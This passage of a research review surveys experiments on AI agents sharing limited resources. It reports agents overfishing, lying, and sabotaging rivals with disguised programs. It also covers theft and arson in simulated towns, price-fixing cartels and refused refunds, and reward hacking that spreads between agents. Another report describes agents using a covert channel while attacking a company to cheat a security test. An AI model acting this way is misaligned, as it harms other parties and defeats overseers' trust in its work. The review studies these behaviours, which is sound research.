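A company can fairly easily tie agents to owners on its own machines. Reid and colleagues write that on the open internet, the technical standards exist but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Revoking credentials is also difficult. Current systems make them expire quickly instead, which is awkward for long-running agents. Even a good system can fail if an agent takes over other people's agents and acts through them, since those agents have genuine owners.

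Charging for use avoids part of the problem, because ten copies of an agent pay ten times as much as one. But prices favour agents with more money. Reid and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which capable agents earn more, buy more computing power and become more capable still. A restrained agent that earns less would still gradually lose its share, because other agents could outbid it.

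### Whether voluntary restraint always fails

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues argued that voluntary restraint does not effectively protect a resource that several organisations share. They wrote that an organisation telling its agents to respect the resource "is quickly out-extracted by counterparties that do not", so the shared rules have to enforce limits. They offered no experiment or citation for that claim, but existing models and experiments on restraint can help test it.

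Almost by definition, an unrestrained agent extracts more of a shared resource than a restrained one. But the restrained agent loses its place only if success in extracting determines which agents stay or multiply, as Reid and colleagues assume when they write of "adaptation pressures". An organisation that keeps its agents because they finish their work can accept that other agents extract more, until the resource runs out.

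Their conclusion fits a single pool that nobody can be kept out of, but it is too strong for other settings. All of Zandee and colleagues' runs with one global stock collapsed. Conditional restraint is voluntary, and between two agents it can hold whenever another round is likely enough. In the local runs, restraint spread without any central authority, though the agents relied on boundaries and monitoring, as Ostrom's communities did. Restraint seems to need something that stops others from taking what restrained users leave, but the users can sometimes provide that themselves.

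Shared rules are not enough either. Reid and colleagues suggest an agreement that obliges each organisation to limit its own agents. Unless somebody checks, an organisation that signs and ignores the limit gains as much as one that never signed. Another suggested control is an automatic brake that throttles use when the total crosses a threshold. This could save the resource, but if it cuts every agent's use by half, an agent that was taking 30 units still gets three times as much as one that was taking 10. To protect the restrained agent's share as well, the brake would have to measure each owner's use and slow only those over their limit.

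## Experiments in which language models share a limited pool

GovSim, the simulation behind the earlier example of five agents and 100 units, puts language models in a commons where only their own restraint protects the stock. Piatti and colleagues wrote three versions with the same mathematics, in which fishers share a lake, shepherds share a pasture, or factory owners pollute a river. In the fishery, a month has four steps:

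1. Each of the five agents privately decides how many tons of fish to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and announces what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss the results in ordinary language. They can propose limits, but nothing holds them to what they agree.
4. The remaining fish double, with the same cap and the same point of collapse as in the earlier example.

The agents therefore make their first catch before talking to each other. Their instructions explain the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation.

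In 2024 Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in groups of five copies of the same model, with five runs of each version of the test. GPT-4o did best. It kept the pool from collapsing for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs and collected an average of 66 units per agent, out of a possible 120. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in one. Llama-3-8B emptied the pool in the first month every time. Some newer models pass the standard test in every run.

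Overuse rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four best models. In most conversations, the agents settled on limits at or below the sustainable level. They rarely scolded anyone, and excuses and punishment together made up about 1% of what they said.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody does that?" It reminded each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. With this reminder, groups lasted four months longer on average and collected 29 more units per agent. However, the reminder both made the agents think about everyone's behavior and gave them the sustainable harvest level, which they would otherwise have had to work out.

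### One unrestrained agent in a restrained group

Piatti and colleagues tested how a cooperating group copes with an outsider. They gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a way of sharing, then added a fifth agent instructed to maximize its own profit without regard for the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, and the average harvest fell from 66 units to 34.8.

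In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the others persuaded it to reduce its catch to a sustainable level. It is less clear whether the newcomer or the others caught more overall. Harvests became much more unequal, but an agent that arrives late misses three months of fishing, which would make harvests unequal even if it took only its share afterwards.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), with three runs per model, and got similar results. In unmixed groups, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo sustained the fish stock, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. The researchers then mixed models to test whether the stronger ones would lead the weaker ones to fish with restraint or would fail along with them.

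| Group | Months survived | Average catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 120.0 |

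A lone GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek agents overfished in the first month, then cut back after the others brought up its catch. In one conversation, it said it had caught 20 tons because it thought this "might help me get ahead", and it agreed to catch 10 if everyone else did the same. The DeepSeek agents took less than their usual share when the fish stock needed to recover.

The stronger model pulled the weaker one towards restraint, but the catch was about 24 tons lower per agent. If the GPT-4o-mini agent accounts for all the inequality in the group's equality score, it finished with about 106 tons and each DeepSeek agent with about 93. This is mild exploitation, because the weaker model ended slightly ahead of the agents that had kept the fish stock from collapsing. It also got five times as much as it gets among its own copies.

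This worked only while overfishers were rare. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted the year. With three or four, the fish were nearly gone before the discussions could help.

The lake collapsed even when four GPT-4-turbo agents shared it with just one GPT-4o-mini agent. The figures are consistent with a simple mistake: after one agent overharvests, the others keep taking their normal share, which the lake can no longer sustain. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the other four take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80 tons and can sustain a total catch of 40. If the group then agrees on 10 tons each per month, it takes 50. The lake would start the third month at 60 tons and the fourth at 20, and would run out in the fourth month, close to the average that Curvo and colleagues observed.

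Both of these tests used an unrestrained agent that could be persuaded to show restraint. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of four agents a more determined defector. Their software wrote this agent a month-by-month plan, including what to take and what to tell the others, and revised it as the game went on. The plans covered open greed, lying, threats, punishment, grabbing early and panic buying.

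Without a defector, groups of GPT-5-mini survived all 12 months in every run and collected 120 units per agent. With one, they lasted 6 months on average and collected 55 units per agent. If the defector again accounts for all the inequality, it got roughly 100 units and each of the others about 40. It would then have finished far ahead of the others but with less than the 120 units it could have had by cooperating, as in the worked example of the greedy agent. Open greed and early grabbing destroyed the pool fastest, and the pool lasted longer when the defector lied.

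The damage was visible only in models that cooperated to begin with. Groups of Mistral-7B survived one month with or without a defector.

### When one agent can take what is left

Every agent in GovSim has the same powers. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents an advantage. Three agents first take up to $30 each from a pool of $120, and the fourth sees what is left before it chooses. A "boss" has the same $30 limit, but a "king" may take everything that remains. In another version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and it may lie. Any money left in the pool doubles each round, up to $120. All four agents run the same model and cannot talk to each other.

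Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what stays in the pool. If all four agents take $15, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and each agent earns 20 points a round, or 240 over 12 rounds. If the others take $15 each but the king takes the last $75 in the first round, the king earns 25 points, the others earn 5 each, and the game ends. The king's 25 points are about a tenth of what it could have earned if all four had kept taking $15.

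Many models did something like this. Borah ran 11 models five times in each version. Compared with groups of equals, the proportion of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king, and 87.3% with a king that could lie. Five of the models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Rounds survived as equals | Rounds with a boss | Rounds with a king | Share of the remainder the king took |
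|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 38% |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 96% |

GPT-4o-mini kept the pool alive for 12 rounds when it shared power equally with the other agents, but destroyed it in one round when it was king and had the power to take more. Restraint among equals is therefore poor evidence that a model will hold back once it has that power. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs where the pool survived under a king, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient selfish agent would.

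### Groups that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm let five agents govern the fishery by law. An agent writes a law as a short Python program, which might cap catches, fine overfishing or remove a member. The software runs the program on a copy of the game to preview its effects, and then the agents vote. A law that passes stays in force. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short.

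Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition. When the lake could yield 50 tons a month and the group needed 35, the group lasted the year without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs with lawmaking, compared with 21 of 40 without it. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank to a yield of 28 tons a month, one of 40 runs succeeded with lawmaking and none succeeded without it.

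A yield of 28 tons is exactly enough for four agents, so removing one member early would have helped the other four. In the basic version of the game, across runs with plentiful and scarce fish combined, 16.9% of proposed laws had a preview that named a member to be removed. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

Voting results depended heavily on the form of the ballot. Rehm took one removal law from an earlier run and put it to repeated votes. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named an immediate victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap.

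Under the worst scarcity, letting the models reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all eleven successful groups had removed members. Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units also raised the rate to 27.5%, but those agents almost stopped proposing removals and shared out the treasury instead.

Exclusion was the restrained agents' best defense in the worked example, so a group that never votes anyone out has given up a strong protection. But these votes are only indirect evidence of whether a group would expel a member for taking too much, because the member facing removal had not necessarily done so. A group could refuse to sacrifice an innocent member but still be willing to expel a cheat.

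### Playing without communication

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed the discussion from GovSim and compared ways of prompting five copies of Qwen3.5-35B, with 50 games for each prompting method. Agents that only reasoned about what they saw kept the pool from collapsing for an average of 26.5% of the year. When each agent had to predict the others' harvests and respond to its prediction, the average rose only to 32.2%.

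Prediction helped so little because an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its own units first, and identical agents all reach that conclusion at the same time. The agents that made no predictions tended to make a different mistake. They worked out that taking half of the pool would let it grow back, which is correct for one harvester, but five agents that each ask for half empty the pool in the first month.

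Yuan and colleagues did much better with their own method, in which each agent works out how the whole group should divide the resource and then takes the share assigned to its label. Groups using this method lasted 85.2% of the year on average. But the agents occasionally divided the entire pool five ways instead of only the half they could safely take, and one such round was enough to end the game. In runs ten times as long, half of the pasture groups had collapsed by month 12 and half of the pollution groups by month 28.

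The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* could not communicate either. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 drew on a shared energy reserve and were instructed to keep their own power supply going. All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum regrowth rate. When demand was 20% higher, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times that rate over the first 12 rounds. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest.

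The researchers also calculated that four selfish planners would keep the reserve going if each valued the next round at 95% of the current one. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why the language models drained it. The models behaved like planners that gave later rounds much less weight. They may also have lacked information, since nobody showed them how the group's demand compared with the peak rate of regrowth.

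### Smarter agents and a fixed number of slots

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Neil Johnson studied seven agents sharing a resource with a fixed capacity of C slots. Each round, every agent decides whether to try for a slot. If no more than C agents try, those that tried gain a point and those that held back lose one. If more than C try, the payoffs are reversed.

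Johnson compared five populations of increasingly sophisticated agents. In the simplest, each agent tries for the resource with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents. The more advanced agents use small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, to forecast demand from recent rounds. Each has a tendency to follow or go against its forecast, and adjusts that tendency as it wins or loses. The most advanced agents also detect which others behave like them and form groups.

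The best-performing population depended on the ratio of slots to agents. When there were slots for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded the resource least often. When there were slots for more than about 60%, the two most advanced populations almost never overloaded it. Johnson found the crossover near one half with 7, 11 and 15 agents.

This happens because learning agents with similar tendencies act together. The seven most advanced agents usually sorted themselves into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three overloads two slots whenever it tries to use them, but fits easily into five. Without the ability to sense groups, even more agents could move at once, so adding that ability reduced overload when slots were scarce, though it made overload somewhat worse when they were plentiful.

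The comparison does not fully support the paper's title. Johnson built the correct ratio into the simplest agents, while the language-model agents never learned the capacity. The simplest population therefore had something like a quota imposed from outside, and with two slots it would still overload the resource in about 32% of rounds. The result is at least as much evidence for the value of a known limit as for the dangers of intelligence. However, Johnson also reports a follow-up in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and did worse than smaller models.

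With one slot for seven agents, the most advanced population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, these agents must have won by holding back in at least 75.7% of all rounds. The restrained agents won those rounds only because the game gives a point for staying out when the resource is overloaded. They got no slot, and in a contest for processor time they would have gained nothing.

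### Poor foresight or unwillingness to hold back

An agent that empties a lake may have miscalculated how many fish it could take, or it may have known it was overfishing and continued anyway. More capable models should miscalculate less often, but greater capability does not by itself make an agent more willing to hold back.

Many of the early failures look like miscalculation. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without a group, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the pool last longer. When Curvo and colleagues repeated the "what if everybody does that" prompt, which includes the sustainable figure, GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake in the first month to a perfect score of 120 tons per agent, whereas a model trying to take as much as possible would have ignored the figure.

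Miscalculation is a weaker explanation for the behavior of Borah's kings, because GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount every time in a separate quiz about the king's game. The six models that took the quizzes also chose long-term restraint over an immediate grab in 92% to 96% of questions, so they generally identified restraint as the option that would earn them more. Simple selfishness is therefore also a poor explanation. The kings may have been playing to finish ahead of the others, or they may have failed to apply their quiz answers in the game.

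How the scenario is described also changes behavior. Curvo and colleagues kept the fishery's mathematics but changed the setting to a shared house where agents must remove trash. Nine of 11 models lasted 11 or 12 months in the house, whereas only three of 12 had sustained the fishery. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told agents in the fishery how they felt about one another. Friendly groups of three managed the resource clearly better than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But friendly groups did not reliably do better than groups told nothing about their relationships, so hostility may account for much of the difference.

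A survival score also doesn't show whether agents held back more than they needed to. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, GPT-4o agents lasted the year in every run but caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons each. No rival took the roughly 40% they gave up, and leaving it uncaught did not benefit the lake, which cannot hold more than 100 tons.

Most of these experiments use copies of one model with the same instructions and powers, so they can show whether a group preserves its resource but provide little evidence on whether restrained agents keep their share against unrestrained ones. The experiments with the greedy newcomer, the mixed fishery and the planned defectors come closer to testing this. So does *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), which includes a population of five altruistic and five selfish agents. In GovSim, however, an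 agent does not gain successors by catching more. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that kind of selection.

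## Contests between restrained and unrestrained AI models

In a fishing simulation, an agent can hurt its neighbors only by taking more fish. On a shared computer, in a market or in a war game, it can also lock rivals out, undercut them or lie to them. An agent that does none of these things may be restrained, or it may lack the skill to do them. The best evidence of restraint comes from agents that knew they could beat a rival by such means and chose not to.

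### Three agents and one program

In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, three agents disabled one another's accounts. Each had its own machine and was told to translate the same Python program, on a fourth machine, into a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could do what its user had asked.

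Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work and protected their own, sometimes with programs disguised as harmless system tools. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one agent takes away the others' access to the machine.
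- **Passivity:** all agents but one give up and refuse to continue.
- **Truce:** all three agree on a way to stop, for example by standing down together.
- **Unsettled:** time runs out with no resolution.

When the outcome is passivity, restrained agents lose. Those that refuse to escalate leave the program to the agent that keeps fighting, which can then finish its translation unopposed. They end up without the program, just as if that agent had locked them out. A passive agent was not necessarily restrained, though. It may have stopped because it thought the fight was wrong or because it had run out of countermeasures.

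With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, one Mythos 5 agent often locked the others out first, then undid the lockout and negotiated. These episodes count as truces because that is how they ended.

The agents that made peace had usually worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. Many removed their malicious code, apologized to one another in notes and asked for a human to decide. An agent that restores access to rivals it has locked out can't be acting from weakness, because it has already won. The 98% figure reflects how readily these agents made peace, but it is little guide to how much damage they did first.

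In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a contest over which language performed best. In one episode, the Rust agent reasoned that a measurable comparison would be constructive and that Rust would probably win. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program, although their users had asked for something else. The Rust agent risked little by proposing a contest it expected to win, so the other two made the sacrifices that restraint required.

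Every episode used three copies of the same model, so a Mythos 5 agent always faced rivals about as willing to stop fighting as it was. If a Mythos 5 agent returned access to an agent that kept fighting, as Opus 4.6 agents often did, it could lose the program permanently.

### Crime and survival in five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer contest, in which agents had to keep themselves alive. The researchers ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each agent's energy drained constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on the awards. It could also steal up to ten credits at a time, punch other agents or set fire to buildings. The rules banned all three actions, but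 the software allowed them so that the researchers could see which agents would break the rules.

In four of the towns, all ten agents ran the same model. The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, a summary by Emergence AI, which ran the experiment.

| Model | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) |
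| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

A town's crime total poorly predicted whether its agents survived. The town with the most crime and the only town without crime both kept all ten agents, so agents could survive with or without restraint.

The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, mostly because they did so little rather than because they were restrained. According to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Their crimes made up about 0.4% of their actions, which implies that the ten agents took only around 500 actions. The Grok agents in the mixed town broke the rules at the same rate.

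The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes there and attribute 216 of them to two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira. The company's count was 352, so both totals are best treated as rough.

Of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, Lovely committed no crimes. Kade broke the rules three times in 4,122 actions, threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the town library twice. Emergence AI presents this as evidence that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But Kade acted only against the agent that had attacked it, which looks more like retaliation than imitation, and retaliation also sustains conditional restraint in repeated games. Both Claude agents seem to have been among the three survivors, since they jointly wrote a letter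 welcoming a planned newcomer as the group's fourth member.

The Grok agents changed much more. Crimes fell from 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbors restrained them. Having fewer neighbors that retaliated could also have reduced crime. In the all-Grok town, the violence began when one agent punched another, which immediately punched back, and such chains of retaliation continued until the end. Crime in the mixed town eventually leveled off, but seven of the ten agents were dead by then, so this isn't good evidence of growing restraint either.

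Agents in the all-Claude town refrained from theft and violence, but they took credits from one another by deception. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of every credit transfer and confirmed 18 cases in that town in which an agent falsely told another that it had no credits left and needed some to survive. This was the most in any town, although the same lie told to five agents counted as five cases. In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed lies came from a Claude agent.

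The instructions encouraged some of the crime. One agent's role included the instruction "Take what you can," and the description of the arson tool reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that broke the rules may therefore have been following its assigned role. The published figures come from one run per town, although Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs gave broadly the same results.

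### Honesty in Diplomacy

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players control the great powers of Europe in 1901. The first to own 18 of the 34 supply centers wins. All units are equally strong and nothing depends on luck, so an attack usually needs another player's support. Players negotiate before each turn and then submit their orders in secret. They can break any promises they make.

In 2025, the technology newsletter company Every had 18 language models play this game in a project called *AI Diplomacy*. Every concluded that the most successful models were the ones that learned to lie and betray. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked close to winning as Germany. According to Every, OpenAI's o3 organized a coalition to stop it but secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won the game itself. Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing, according to the makers'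 announcement on Product Hunt.

Claude Opus 4 may have lost because it was honest, because it moved its units badly, or both. *Diplomacy* also measures only relative success. According to Every, Claude models often choose peace over victory, and a player with that preference loses under the rules even if it gets peace.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a more controlled comparison. The model under test always played France against the same opponents, in 20 games. Larger models scored higher on average, and the smallest ones scored lowest, which suggests that general ability matters a good deal. o3 and Kimi-K2 did best, but the other players' messages to them differed markedly in tone, so there may be more than one way to negotiate successfully. The researchers also had these two models play without messages, which helps separate skill at moving units from skill at talking. Measuring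 how much a model loses by being honest, though, would require the same model to play the same position both with and without permission to lie.

### Price wars and price fixing

Restraint between sellers can hurt their customers by keeping prices higher. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, and 90 customers each buy one item from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 14, each sells 30 items and earns 120. A seller that drops its price to 13 sells all 90 and earns 270, while the others earn nothing. If the others match the lower price, each of the three earns 90.

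These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which holding back means keeping prices high. If the other sellers would respond to a price cut by charging 13 from then on, the rule for repeated games implies that a seller does best to stay at 14 when the chance of another round is at least (270 − 120)/(270 − 90), or about 83%.

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this kind and told each to maximize its own profit. The agents held back from competing because doing so was profitable. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny without one by watching a public list.

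*Vending-Bench* is a longer market test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent must order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In one contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

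GPT-5.6 Sol broke the deal but did not win the contest. Opus 5 may have won by buying more cheaply or managing its stock better, so its victory isn't evidence that keeping a deal helps a model win. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a news aggregator's page on the company behind the benchmark, mentions that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs and still underperformed, so ruthless tactics evidently do not make up for poor business decisions.

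Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Claude lied to rivals, threatened them, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a competitive version of the benchmark, after Anthropic had trained it on business tasks and to resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. This suggests that training can remove restraint unintentionally, and that a developer who trains an agent to resist exploitation can end up with one that exploits others.

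### How much deception adds to sales and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured whether a model becomes less honest when it learns to win over an audience. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the versions that most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Throughout the study, they told the models to remain truthful.

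Their summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the last pair comes from a single trained model. The sales figures combine two training methods, and the election figures combine two models. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model beat its untrained version in 56.3% of comparisons.

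The results for text feedback alone look like this:

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
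| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers. Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more readers, so competition for attention doesn't always lead to falsehood.

The table also gives a rough upper limit on the lies' contribution. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 points more than an even share after training, but only 0.3% more of them were deceptive. Even if each extra deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. Most of the advantage must have come from other changes in the writing.

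This suggests that honesty reduces the gain from training much less than El and Zou's summary implies. A company that trained its model the same way but filtered out false claims might keep most of the gain. However, the calculation counts only messages that a second model, GPT-4o, flagged as deceptive, and subtler exaggeration could also help sales. One trained model described a watch case as made from "high-quality materials", which the researchers consider a gray area, while another invented the detail that it was silicone.

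El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The advantage held outside the simulation, but it doesn't follow that people preferred the false claims.

### Teams that sideline their cautious members

AI agents can also show less restraint in a group than they would alone. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared single agents with teams running the same models on ten business consulting tasks and two programming tasks. Each task was designed so that the business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Across all 12 tasks, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics.

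In one task, a bank asked how to make more profit from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed a financial health program instead. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed identifying customers from low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

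The single agent's low business score of 0.1 reflects a refusal, so at least in this task restraint can be distinguished from lower ability. But in some runs of the same task, the team found a solution with a high ethics score and a middling business score, which suggests that the single agent gave up more profit than it needed to.

The teams behaved this way partly because of how they divided the work. An agent responsible for web searches or financial projections concentrated on its own part, and in the programming tasks no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. Agents also competed within the consulting teams. Some raised ethical objections, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations, so the restrained agents lost influence over the result even though no one had refuted their arguments.

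The gap varied greatly by model. It was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. It was also smaller for other companies' models, but their single agents already followed Anthropic's ethical guidelines less closely, so they had less restraint to lose. Whether a team was flat or hierarchical made little difference.

### Restraint lost through contact

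Restrained agents can also become unrestrained by watching others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced whatever the faulty test expected, although its instructions forbade this. The only visible measure of success was a shared record that labeled work as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not, so honest agents' work was marked rejected.

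When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

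Some of these agents may simply have learned how to cheat. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. But approval mattered too. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author. The agents saw the same code in both cases, so they must have become less willing to cheat.

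In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheating submissions. The cheats stayed in the record even when the reviewer rejected them, so other agents could still copy them. Of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 cheated too.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It evidently understood the problem and had a cheat that worked, so a lack of ability can't explain its honesty. This may not hold for all Claude models. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and co-workers, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

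Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agent was replaced or retrained, but each restrained agent that started cheating gave its neighbors another example of cheating.

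Seeing honest teammates fail, like seeing neighbors cheat, can discourage agents from restraint. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with about 1% or fewer of those with an empty record.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others. In the networks, their warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds. In smaller teams with one cheater and unlabeled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the record had no label.

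The effect also faded quickly when the context changed. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Exposure therefore seems to have changed agents' behavior in a particular setting without lastingly changing the model.

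Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory when, according to Anderson, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. The agents exchanged messages through a channel they had set up, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find this channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so contact may have reinforced misconduct that had already begun.

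## Whether selection among AI systems favours those that hold back less

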